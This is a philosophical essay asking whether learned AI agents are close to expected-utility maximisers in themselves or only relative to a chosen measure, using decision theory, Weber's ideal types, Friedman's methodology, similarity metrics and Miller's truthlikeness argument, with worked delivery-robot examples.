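# Do learned agents approximate expected-utility maximisers in themselves, or only relative to a chosen evaluation?

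## The question and the concepts it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An expected-utility maximiser has one fixed utility function and always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. Economists have long modelled consumers and investors this way. Some writers on AI safety claim that AI systems that learn their behaviour through training are also approximately expected-utility maximisers, or will become so as they grow more capable.

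No real agent maximises expected utility exactly, so the question is whether learned agents do so approximately. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. They will almost certainly fail, although the answer (181 and 457) follows from arithmetic they already accept. A perfect maximiser would win the money. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that AI agents also fall short of the ideal because their computational resources are finite. Anyone who calls a trained system nearly a maximiser therefore has to explain what "nearly" means. The dispute is over whether closeness to the ideal is a fact about the system or depends on what the person modelling it wants to predict, evaluate or prevent.

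Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an influential version of the claim. It argues that inconsistent preferences lead to waste and that strong optimisation removes any waste that is easy to detect, so humans should be unable to predict large inconsistencies in a highly optimised agent. This conclusion is about how the agent looks to humans, and the entry concedes that perfect coherence requires more computation than a bounded agent has.

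In a transcribed 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, a fellow researcher on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a claim about the agent's own workings. He predicted that a "large blob of layers" trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible paths through time, and roughly multiply the two to divide its resources among competing plans. Ngo kept asking what successful predictions the theory had already made. He found it strange that a theory with such strong claims about future systems had so few successful predictions about things people can check now.

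Forum writers also disagree about the trend. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* says that the pressures toward the ideal roughly scale with capability, and that humans have got only part of the way there. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that no animal, including humans, shows strong coherence, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce it.

The question matters because an observer who knows an expected-utility maximiser's utilities and beliefs can predict its choices in untested situations. Some conclusions may follow even when the utilities are unknown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes an agent whose strategy always has at least as much expected utility as any other available strategy, and leaves open which outcomes the agent ranks highest. Such an analysis can be right about maximisers and still not apply to any trained system. *How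 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that whether a learned system recognises and acts on an incentive in a model is a separate empirical question.

A system far from the ideal of expected-utility maximisation could still do harm, but of a different kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, contrast systems that consistently pursue a wrong goal with systems whose errors serve no goal, and compare the harm from such errors to industrial accidents. A safety engineer would prepare differently for the two kinds of harm.

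### Expected utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes. The short route has a 0.9 probability of delivering the parcel early, which is worth 10 to the robot, and a 0.1 probability of a crash, which is worth −50. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The long route always delivers the parcel late, which is worth 6, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. A robot that takes the short route forgoes 2 units of expected utility, which is its loss on the decision even if it arrives safely. The theory doesn't specify how bad a crash should be. If a crash were worth −20 instead, the short route's expected utility would be 7 and the maximiser would take that route.

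The formalism allows the probabilities to be either the agent's degrees of belief or objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The choice between these readings affects how an agent's mistakes are scored. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone chose well given its own beliefs but terribly given the true chances.

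In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how utilities can be derived from preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it requires an agent's preferences among lotteries to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
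- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M, and some other gamble between L and N is worse than M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still does so after the same third lottery replaces the same share of each.

People violate independence fairly reliably. In a simplified version of the Allais paradox that Arbital describes, most people take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Yet most also take a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million, which is the original choice with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into both options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, on the ground that a person may have no judgement about some pairs of options.

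If an agent satisfies all four axioms, then by the theorem there is a utility function such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when L has at least as much expected utility. Results of this type are called representation theorems. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives a function that represents the same preferences.

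The theorem concerns an agent's preferences and leaves open how the agent chooses. An agent can maximise expected utility through habit or rules of thumb, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that stopping to calculate is often worse than just acting, because calculation takes time. The theorem also supplies no utility function for an agent that violates independence, whether on one pair of lotteries in a million or on every pair, so we need a separate definition of approximate maximisation.

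### What training produces

A learned agent is a system whose way of choosing actions comes from training rather than from rules a designer wrote. Its core is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values. For a language model, training first adjusts these values so that the network assigns higher probability to the words that come next in human writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for producing AI agents, the network acts, its actions are scored with a numerical reward, and the values are adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns its next action. The rule may involve randomness.

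Training increases the reward, but the reward is part of the training procedure, and the finished policy can run without it. The reward therefore need not be the agent's utility function, although Naudé lists reward and loss functions among the AI equivalents of utility functions. Levine warns that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their utility function, especially in situations unlike those they trained on.

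If the delivery robot's developers reward it for delivering parcels early on streets where the short route is always clear, it might learn something about parcels and what they are worth, or it might equally learn to turn left at the bakery. Both policies earn full reward on those streets, so reward alone does not distinguish them, and the difference shows only when the streets change. Hägele and colleagues make the related point that language models are dynamical systems and not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers.

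A policy with no utility function inside it might still choose much as a maximiser would, so none of this refutes the claim about behaviour. Calling a system "approximately an expected-utility maximiser" can mean that its choices come close to the ideal or that its internal workings do, and evidence for one need not support the other.

### Two agents and four measures

Suppose agents A and B have the same utility function and each face 1,000 decisions. A misses the best option 100 times and loses 1 unit of utility each time, while B misses it once and loses 1,000 units. Which agent is closer to an expected-utility maximiser?

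B is closer to maximising expected utility if we count correct choices, but A is closer if we average the loss over all the decisions. A third measure uses a tolerance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) models an approximately maximising AI system as one that can be relied on to reject an option only when some alternative beats it by more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 5 units, A ranks higher because all its small errors fall within the margin and B's blunder does not. With a margin of 0.5, B ranks higher.

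| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Closer to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that are best | 90% | 99.9% | B |
| Average loss per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | A |
| Share of choices within 5 units of the best | 100% | 99.9% | A |
| Share of choices within 0.5 units of the best | 90% | 99.9% | B |

More data would not help, because the example includes every choice the two agents made and the resulting losses. Real systems raise the same difficulty. Hägele and colleagues measure a model's error-incoherence, the fraction of its error that comes from inconsistency across repeated attempts rather than from a steady bias. A model can make fewer errors than another and still have higher error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family of language models, they found that larger models did better on the hardest questions but had higher error-incoherence, though the trend in error-incoherence was noisy.

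The example shows that closeness is evaluation-relative, meaning that "A is closer than B" is neither true nor false until someone or something supplies a measure. A stronger claim is that closeness is interest-relative, so that the modeller's purposes supply the measure. This claim has some plausibility. Someone who wants to guess an agent's next choice can model B as a maximiser and be right 999 times in 1,000, but someone who has to insure the agents should worry far more about B. The opposing view is that closeness is intrinsic, so that facts about the agent determine the right measure whatever anyone wants to know.

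Evaluation-relativity does not entail interest-relativity, because the need for a measure does not settle where the measure comes from. Suppose A and B are organisms and utility tracks their surviving offspring. Natural selection would tend to favour A's lineage, and would have done so before any biologist took an interest in either organism. A defender of interest-relativity can reply that selection explains only which organism leaves more descendants, and that the biologist still decides to treat this as the test of closeness. That may be right, but it is a further claim that does not follow from the figures for A and B.

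This comparison does not clearly support the intrinsic view either. The agents' shared utility function is an obvious candidate for a measure that they themselves supply, and by that measure B has lost 1,000 and A only 100. But these losses measure how well each agent did, which may not be the same as how close it is to being a maximiser. If B runs a sound expected-utility calculation with one faulty line, while A follows habits that happen to work, then B is closer judged by its internal workings. Average loss also depends on which decisions an agent faced, so B would have a perfect record if it had never met its one bad case. Average loss can therefore be independent of any observer and still not be intrinsic in the stricter sense, which excludes facts about the agent's environment.

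The example also simplifies the problem by giving both agents the same known utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not fix the scale of a utility function, so losses under two different functions have no common unit. A more serious problem is that a real system does not come with a specified utility function. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* repeats a point from earlier discussion that one can trivially model seemingly anything as a utility maximiser if one can choose the function freely. For example, under a function that scores whatever A did as the best thing it could have done, A's 100 errors no longer count as errors. A claim that an agent is close to an expected-utility maximiser therefore needs some limit on the eligible utility functions, as well as a measure of closeness.

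### Evidence that bears on the question

Philosophical work on ideal types, deliberately pure models that real cases never fully match, can clarify what it means to be close to such a model, but it cannot show that any trained system is close. Coherence arguments aim to show that departing from expected-utility maximisation harms an agent by the agent's own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out these arguments premise by premise. If sound, they would give a reason, based on the agent's own standards, for counting some departures as worse than others.

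Since the 1970s, economists have measured how far consumers are from maximising utility, and their indices differ from one another much as the measures of A and B do. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) compares five of them. The Houtman–Maks index is the number of purchases an analyst must discard before the rest fit a utility function, which resembles counting errors. The Afriat index is the fraction of the budget that the consumer misspent, which is more like average loss. The swaps index, from *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, is the number of alternatives that would have to change places with the chosen one. If such indices ranked actual AI systems the same way, the choice among them would matter little in practice.

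Choice experiments on language models test the axioms more directly, and the results so far are mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven models and used them to predict choices left out of the fitting, with 94.4% average accuracy, though the paper's main subject is a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites tests that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that generated more reasoning text. These experiments can show how consistent a system's answers are in a given setting, but results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating the results as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

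Behavioural measures of goal-directedness assess how well assuming that a system has a goal explains or predicts what it does. Researchers can use them to test the prediction that more capable systems come closer, by a stated measure, to ideal expected-utility maximisation. Studies of trained networks' internals could reveal whether any component functions as a utility function. Finding one would strongly support treating closeness to the ideal as a fact about the agent, but researchers would still have to specify how faithfully the agent's choices must follow that component for the agent to count as close.

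## Ideal types and closeness for a purpose

The expected-utility maximiser is one of many deliberately idealised models in the social sciences. Philosophers have long asked how such models relate to real cases, and one tradition holds that a real case approximates an ideal only for some purpose. If that is right, we can't say whether a trained system is nearly a maximiser without specifying the purpose.

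### How an ideal type is built

The classic account of ideal types is Max Weber's 1904 essay *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*. In Weber's example, a historian forms a concept of the medieval "city economy" by picking out features of real cities, exaggerating them, and fitting them together into a consistent picture, rather than by averaging the economies of all the cities on record. The features are often faint, and some cities lack some of them altogether. Weber calls the result a utopia because no actual city matches it. The historian then asks how closely each real city approximates the picture.

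Weber holds that an ideal type helps historians form hypotheses but is not itself a hypothesis. A single city that didn't fit would count against a hypothesis about all medieval cities, but not against the ideal type, because the historian never claimed that any city fits it. Suppose a theorist works out how a society organised strictly on handicraft principles would turn into a capitalist one. If the reasoning is correct and medieval history took a different course, then medieval society was not, in some respects, a strict handicraft society. The model is useful here because this mismatch leads the historian to look for the parts that were organised differently.

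The rational agent of economics is also an ideal type. Halas (2016), in *Weber's Ideal Types and Idealization*, quotes Weber's lecture notes on how economists construct it. They ignore every motive that does not come from material needs, and they pretend that people have qualities they lack or have only imperfectly. The expected-utility maximiser is idealised in the second way too, since it has a complete ranking of all lotteries, which few people could claim to have.

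Weber thought that the investigator's interests determine which features an ideal type exaggerates. Scholars could, in his view, construct a great many ideal types of capitalist culture, all different and all drawing on real traits, because people find different things about capitalism significant. Halas gives the example of the First World War, which one historian might think of mainly in terms of imperialism and another in terms of the unprecedented use of tanks. A society could therefore be close to one ideal type of capitalism and far from another, and Weber saw no way to tell from the society alone which comparison is the right one.

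In Weber's account, the facts also help determine which characteristics are essential. He imagines a scholar who wants to know how the "sectarian spirit" influenced modern culture. Her interest explains why she studies sects, but she must treat as essential the characteristics that actually produced the influence, and she can be mistaken about which ones did.

Weber also warned against treating ideal types as forces at work in history. He thought Marx's laws of development were uniquely valuable for comparing with real societies, but pernicious when people took them for real tendencies. People could make a similar mistake with maximisers. Yudkowsky's prediction that training will lead networks to weigh outcomes and paths through time is a hypothesis about a real tendency, so it needs evidence about what training does. The maximiser could be an excellent ideal type for studying trained networks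 even if his prediction were false.

### Good enough for the purpose in hand

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman defended economic theory against the complaint that real firms do not maximise their returns. He held that we should judge a theory's assumptions by whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and that we can tell this only from how accurate the theory's predictions are (quoted in Hoyningen-Huene, 2021, *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*).

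Friedman's main illustration is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman calls whether that is close to zero a foolish question by itself. It seems to be close for a compact ball dropped from a roof, because the formula gives almost exactly the right time, but it is not close for a feather. The formula is less accurate for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet than for one dropped from a roof, even though the air is thinner at that height. So the assumption of a vacuum can be nearer the truth in one case than in another and still give a less accurate prediction.

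Friedman offers two standards for deciding how large an error has to be before the formula fails. The first is the accuracy of a rival theory that is equally acceptable on other grounds. The second applies when a more accurate theory exists but costs more to use. The user then has to weigh the extra accuracy against the extra cost, and how much the accuracy is worth depends on the user's purpose.

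Hoyningen-Huene argues that Friedman owed much of this to Weber. Friedman's essay uses the term "ideal types" six times without citing Weber. Friedman also attended a Chicago seminar in 1935 or 1936, according to a fellow participant, in which the economist Frank Knight took the group line by line through three chapters of Weber's main work. The evidence is circumstantial, but the connection would make sense of Friedman's notorious remark that more significant theories tend to have more unrealistic assumptions. Hoyningen-Huene reads these unrealistic assumptions as ideal types, which economists construct to isolate the features crucial to a problem.

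Hoyningen-Huene also finds that Friedman failed to distinguish two sorts of false assumption. The formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance and treats gravity as constant, and a physicist can correct both simplifications by adding the missing factors. But Friedman also treats the leaves of a tree as if each one sought to maximise the sunlight it receives, and an expert billiard player as if she solved equations before each shot. These models replace the real process with a different one that has nearly the same effect. Adding missing factors to the model of sunlight-seeking leaves wouldn't turn it into a description of how leaves actually grow. When such a replacement works, it does so because some further process, such as natural selection, has made the two effects coincide.

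The claim that learned agents are nearly maximisers could involve either sort of assumption. If a trained network contains something like a utility function and makes errors in applying it, then the maximiser is a simplified picture of the network and can be improved by adding the errors. If the network runs on habits that training has tuned to produce similar choices, then the maximiser is a replacement, and only its choices are close to the network's. Both models pass Friedman's test if their predictions are right. That seems fine for predicting the agent in familiar conditions, but it is riskier elsewhere, because a replacement stays accurate only where the tuning still holds. For example, a maximiser model of the delivery robot that learned to turn left at the bakery would predict its route well until the streets changed.

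### Useful untruths about rational agents

Kwame Anthony Appiah's book *As If* (2017) applies a similar idea to minds. Appiah takes it from Hans Vaihinger, a German philosopher who published *The Philosophy of "As If"* in 1911. According to Adam Toon's review, Appiah learns from Vaihinger that when we idealise, we proceed as if something we know to be false were true, and that we do so because the resulting model is useful for some purpose. Appiah calls idealisations "useful untruths".

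One of Appiah's main examples is the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Appiah reads this as a clear case of Vaihinger's "as if", although he admits that Dennett, who has defended beliefs as real patterns in behaviour, might disagree. Only a perfectly rational being, which Appiah calls a Cognitive Angel, would have beliefs and desires in the full sense. The rest of us have "sorta" beliefs and "sorta" desires, and Appiah says that being sorta true is a special way of being false. On this view, calling a system approximately a maximiser means that it is not one but that treating it as one is useful.

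Toon points out that Appiah's discussion involves two pretences, either of which we could adopt without the other. We might treat people as if they were rational, or as if they had certain states inside them. For a learned agent, the first pretence concerns its choices and the second its internal workings.

Toon also doubts that our ordinary talk of beliefs and desires requires such a high standard of rationality. In an example he takes from Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, John knows that he is allergic to chocolate and eagerly eats a chocolate bar anyway. This is hardly rational, but John surely wants the chocolate. If Toon is right, we can attribute goals to an imperfect agent without first comparing it with a perfect one. A trained system could then have goals and pursue them effectively while being far from an expected-utility maximiser.

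Appiah's view of decision theory shows that an idealisation can be useful without being close to what it idealises. He does not expect the perfectly rational agent, which he calls a Cognitive Angel, to predict human behaviour in detail, and he doubts that people should try to live up to it. He values it because it lets philosophers define degrees of belief and desire as the states that would play certain roles in a version of us with unlimited computational power. It could serve this purpose even if no human being behaved much like a Cognitive Angel.

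### Where the modeller's weights enter

Philosophers of science have tried to say more exactly what it means for a model to resemble its target, the thing it is a model of. Ronald Giere proposed that scientists who use a model claim that it is similar to the target in certain respects and to certain degrees. Without the respects the claim would be nearly empty, since any two things are alike in some way. Michael Weisberg turned the idea into a formula, adapting the psychologist Amos Tversky's work on how people judge similarity. The modeller lists the features of the model and of the target and gives each feature a weight. In a simplified form:

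similarity = shared ÷ (shared + model only + target only)

Here "shared" is the total weight of the features that the model and target have in common, and each of the other two terms is the total weight of the features that only one of them has. The score is 1 if the model and target share every feature that carries weight, and 0 if they share none of them.

Suppose a dispatcher and a planner want to know how similar the robot with the bakery habit is to an expected-utility maximiser. The dispatcher will keep it on its usual streets, while the planner wants to send it to a new city. They agree on every fact about the robot but weigh the facts differently.

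| Feature | Which has it | Dispatcher's weight | Planner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route on the usual streets | Both | 4 | 1 |
| Ranks the usual routes consistently | Both | 4 | 1 |
| Takes the best route on unfamiliar streets | Maximiser only | 1 | 4 |
| Turns left at any bakery | Robot only | 1 | 2 |

The dispatcher's score is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 and the planner's is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Weisberg lets the modeller's research question set the weights. He also separates features of a system's mechanism from its other features, so a modeller who cares only about the robot's choices can give its internal workings no weight.

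The two users' scores differ because their purposes differ, but neither user can choose a score. Once the dispatcher has fixed her features and weights, the robot's behaviour determines its score, which is 0.8, and she could be wrong about that score if she misjudged how the robot behaves.

Some comparisons also have the same result whatever the weights. If a second robot matches the first but also takes the best route on unfamiliar streets, it scores at least as high as the first for the dispatcher, the planner, and anyone else who uses this list. The weights affect the ranking only when each of two systems is closer to the ideal in some respect, as with agents A and B. A critic could still object to the list of features, which the modeller also chose.

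### False assumptions and real causes

Realists about idealisation accept that modellers use false assumptions for their own ends, but hold that a model's usefulness also depends on facts independent of those ends. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, compares false assumptions to the controls in a laboratory experiment. One of his examples is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of land use, which assumes a flat, uniformly fertile plain with a single town in the middle and perfectly informed, rational farmers. Land costs more near the town and transport costs more far from it, so in the model different kinds of farming form concentric rings. No real region looks like this, but by assuming away rivers, hills and other towns, Thünen isolated one cause, distance from the town. That cause also operates around real cities, where other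 causes disturb the rings. If so, the model is useful because of a fact about land use that does not depend on economists' interests.

Mäki uses this idea to correct Friedman's comparison between physics and economics. Friedman argued that if physicists may assume a vacuum, economists may assume that firms maximise profits. Mäki replies that assuming a vacuum removes a disturbance, so the matching assumption in economics is that firms have no motive other than profit. Profit maximisation itself corresponds to gravity, the cause the model is supposed to isolate.

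This correction seems right, and it matters for trained agents. A modeller can assume away an agent's limited computation, random errors and stray habits. On the realist view, this isolates a real cause only if something in the agent would still push its choices towards higher expected utility without those disturbances. Whether such a cause exists depends on the agent, not on the modeller's purposes.

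Appiah considers a realist view of this sort about people, drawing on Nancy Cartwright's work on models in physics. Perhaps our beliefs and desires would work as a Cognitive Angel's do if nothing else in our minds interfered. Toon replies that many human errors do not look like the result of interference. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people who had read a description of a politically active woman called Linda judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman say people made this error because they judged how well Linda fitted a stereotype. As Toon notes, this explanation describes how people form beliefs and involves no outside force that disrupts the process. If a trained system's errors likewise come from its normal way of choosing,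 we have no reason to suppose that it would maximise expected utility if disturbances were removed.

Even if the realist is right about causes, it does not follow that an agent is close to an expected-utility maximiser. The agent could have a real tendency to maximise expected utility and still choose very differently from a maximiser because other parts of it interfere. Similarly, gravity acts on a feather just as it acts on a cannonball, but air resistance makes the feather fall very differently than it would in a vacuum.

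Mäki's own account of closeness refers to purposes. An economist who models a country as having no foreign trade usually knows that it has some. According to Mäki, she can instead claim that the trade is negligible for her purpose in using the model. That claim is true or false regardless of what she wants, but it is incomplete until she states the purpose. So one can be a realist about the causes that a model isolates and still think that whether the model is close enough depends on what it is for.

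A model can also serve as a benchmark, which is how Mäki thinks Weber meant ideal types to work. An economist might work out what a perfectly rational trader would do, find that real traders did something else, and explain the difference by factors the model leaves out, such as panic or misinformation. The benchmark doesn't have to be close to actual behaviour, so researchers can measure how language models depart from expected-utility maximisation without assuming that the departures are small.

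### When closer is not better

The ideals discussed so far are models for describing and explaining. Weber insisted that ideal types in this sense imply no approval, and noted that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions. He also noticed that writers slip from this kind of ideal to ideals of what is good. A historian's account of the essence of Christianity, for example, often contains what the historian thinks Christianity ought to be. Expected utility theory makes this slip easy because people use it both to model choices and to say which choices are rational. A reader may therefore assume, without further argument, that an agent which more closely resembles a maximiser also chooses better.

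Economists and political philosophers call the flaw in this assumption the problem of second best. If we cannot meet one condition of an ideal, meeting more of the others may leave us worse off. Oba (2024) discusses several examples in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*. Robert Goodin describes someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, which is unavailable. A new silver Toyota matches the ideal in two respects out of three and a week-old black Jaguar matches it in none, but the buyer wants a luxury car and would rather have the Jaguar. David Estlund imagines a patient who is prescribed three pills and may be worse off taking only two than taking none.

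The same thing can happen inside an expected-utility calculation, where correcting one of two faults can lead to a worse choice. The delivery robot described earlier should take the long route, worth 6, because the short route's expected utility is only 4. A faulty version of the robot still values early delivery at 10, but it believes that the probability of a crash is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and a coding error sets the utility of a crash to −20 instead of −50. It calculates that the short route is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 and correctly takes the long route. If an engineer corrects only the probability, the calculation becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the robot takes the short route and forgoes 2 units of expected utility.

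Oba thinks that philosophers have made too much of such cases. The cases show that approximating an ideal can fail, but not that it fails often or that failures are hard to avoid. A buyer who understands that she wants luxury will give the brand more weight than the colour, and a patient who knows that the pills interact will treat them as a single unit. Oba therefore defends "sophisticated approximation", in which reformers use what they know about why an ideal is valuable to choose which aspects to compare and which to group together. They then move towards the ideal in steps, learn from the results, and use a different approach when they expect a step to go badly.

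Oba imagines that Americans take as their economic ideal the German system of co-determination, in which workers share in running companies. If similarity to the German system correlated with desirability at about 0.7, some reforms would make things worse, but a long series of them should still bring an improvement. Oba stipulates the 0.7 and admits that such correlations are extremely difficult to know. Oba also argues that moving closer to an ideal can make the ideal easier to reach and teach people more about it, even when a particular step makes things worse.

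Oba's advice works for the robot. If we compare each robot's overall estimate of the short route's value with the correct figure, instead of counting faults, the robot with two faults is exactly right and the half-repaired robot is off by 3. At least in this case, the robot that is closer by this measure also chooses better. We could pick the better comparison only because we knew what made a choice good, which here was the robot's own utility function, not what an observer wanted from it.

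### Closeness or the choice of model

Much of the case that approximation depends on a purpose concerns which model to use and how much accuracy to demand from it. The purpose can affect whether the formula for falling bodies is accurate enough, but not how long a ball or a feather takes to fall. If someone drops both from the same roof, the ball's time will be closer to the formula's prediction than the feather's, whatever error an observer is willing to tolerate.

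The case is stronger when closeness involves several respects at once, since the features of the dispatcher's robot do not by themselves determine how to weight those respects in a single score. But this shows only that closeness is relative to an evaluation. Weber, Friedman and Weisberg do not establish that the weights can come only from somebody's interests. They were describing how scientists use models, and scientists always use models for some purpose, so their examples could hardly have included a measure with any other source.

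A defender of interest-relativity can fairly reply that facts about closeness by a stated measure are trivial, because every system is at some distance from the ideal by every measure, including measures nobody would care about. If closeness is intrinsic, something about the agent has to make one measure the right one, and the feather example shows that a real maximising cause is not enough. This reply does not establish interest-relativity, so both sides still have something to prove.

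The claim that a language model is close enough to a maximiser for researchers to predict its answers in a certain kind of test is complete, and they can check it. The claim that systems come closer to the ideal as they grow more capable is incomplete unless they come closer in every relevant respect, in which case the weight given to each respect would not matter. The Qwen3 results from Hägele and colleagues, though noisy, give some reason to doubt that they do, since larger models had both higher accuracy on the hardest questions and higher error-incoherence. Someone who cares mainly about correct answers and someone who cares mainly about how consistent the errors are could therefore disagree about whether those models had moved towards the ideal.

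## Whether closeness can be independent of the observer

Philosophers of science have argued about closeness to the truth since the 1960s. They wanted to say that science makes progress even though most of its theories turn out to be false, which requires some false theories to be closer to the truth than others. For example, the solar system has eight planets, so saying it has nine is false, but seems closer to the truth than saying it has nine billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) reviews attempts to define this closeness. Those attempts led to probably the strongest argument that closeness depends on the observer, which also applies to agents.

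### Miller's weather example

Suppose weather has only three features: it is hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. Today it is hot, rainy and windy. According to Theory 1, it is rainy and windy but not hot. According to Theory 2, it is none of the three. Theory 1 has one error and Theory 2 has three, so Theory 1 seems closer to the truth.

In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller introduced two new terms for describing the weather. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can describe all the same states of the weather as "hot", "rainy" and "windy".

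| | Usual vocabulary | Errors | Miller's vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory 1 | Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory 2 | Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

According to Theory 1, the weather is rainy but not hot, so it is not Minnesotan, and windy but not hot, so it is not Arizonan. Theory 1 is now wrong about all three features. According to Theory 2, the weather is neither hot nor rainy, which makes it Minnesotan, and neither hot nor windy, which makes it Arizonan. Theory 2 is now wrong only about the heat. The error counts have swapped, although neither the weather nor the theories have changed.

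Logic alone gives no reason to prefer our vocabulary to Miller's. His words may seem artificial because he defines them by combining ours, but someone who grew up with his vocabulary could say the same about our words. They would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan". A theory with no errors in one vocabulary has none in the other, so the argument applies only to closeness to the truth and not to truth itself.

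### The same reversal for an agent's decisions

Suppose delivery robots P and Q each make one trip on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. An expected-utility maximiser would take the best route every day. P takes a wrong route only on Monday, while Q takes a wrong route on all three days.

We could describe the same trips by asking whether the robot took the best route on Monday, whether Tuesday's result matched Monday's, and whether Wednesday's result matched Monday's. For a maximiser all three answers are yes. For P all three are no. For Q only the first is no, because it was wrong on all three days. Under this description, Q differs from the maximiser in one respect and P differs in three.

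Whether an agent's results match is a natural thing to ask, unlike whether weather is "Minnesotan". An engineer who has watched only Monday's trip needs to know this to guess what the robot will do for the rest of the week. For a similar reason, Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent a language model's errors are separately from how many it makes. So we can't dismiss the second description of the robots as a logical trick.

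### Boyd's triviality worry

Closeness might also be too easy to achieve. In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, Boyd, a realist about science, tries to answer the objection that any consistent theory is approximately true in some respect, and that any sequence of such theories makes progress in some respect. The parallel worry is that every agent approximates a maximiser in some respect, so any series of language models would come closer to the ideal in some respect, however trivial.

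In conversation we usually avoid this problem because the context makes clear which respects matter. Teller (2016), in *Modeling Truth*, suggests that when we call a statement accurate without qualification, we usually mean it is accurate enough for the interests at stake. Barrett (2008), in *Approximate Truth and Descriptive Nesting*, writes that whether Newtonian mechanics is approximately true or radically false "depends on what one cares about". If only our interests can select the relevant respects, closeness is relative to those interests.

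Boyd thinks explanations can determine which respects are relevant to closeness. He wants to explain why scientific methods are reliable, so for him the relevant respects are the ones this explanation needs. Newtonian mechanics helped physicists develop relativity partly because it was accurate for bodies moving much slower than light and came with reliable ways to measure physical quantities. For this explanation, that accuracy and those methods matter more than its mistaken picture of space and time.

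Boyd argues that he can't just pick whichever respects make old theories look good, because each explanation also has to fit what other sciences have found independently. Evolutionary biologists have no general formula for how much natural selection or random genetic drift contributed to a given trait, but they can check a proposed explanation against genetics, geology and studies of animal behaviour. Similarly, someone might claim that a trained system resembles a maximiser in the respects that explain why it keeps finding ways around obstacles. Researchers could show this claim to be false by finding that a few memorised detours explain the system's success.

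This seems like a good answer to the triviality worry, but it leaves some role for interests. Boyd accepts that which properties are relevant depends on what someone is trying to explain or predict, and that even for one project, several ways of "cutting the world at its joints" may be equally good. But he denies that our interests help to make the causal relations what they are, so once an observer has chosen what to explain, the world determines which features explain it.

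### Are some descriptions more natural?

A realist can apply a similar idea to Miller's example and say that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" stand for real properties, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" do not. The philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science has to discover which words stand for genuine properties.

This reply makes closeness hard to estimate when we don't yet know which properties are genuine. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy, and we compare Theory 1 with a rival that differs only in denying the rain. In the usual vocabulary, Theory 1 must be closer to the truth, whatever the rest of the weather is like. But in Miller's vocabulary, if the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, Theory 1 makes three errors and the rival two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might find evidence about which properties are genuine, for example by learning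 which enter into causal relations.

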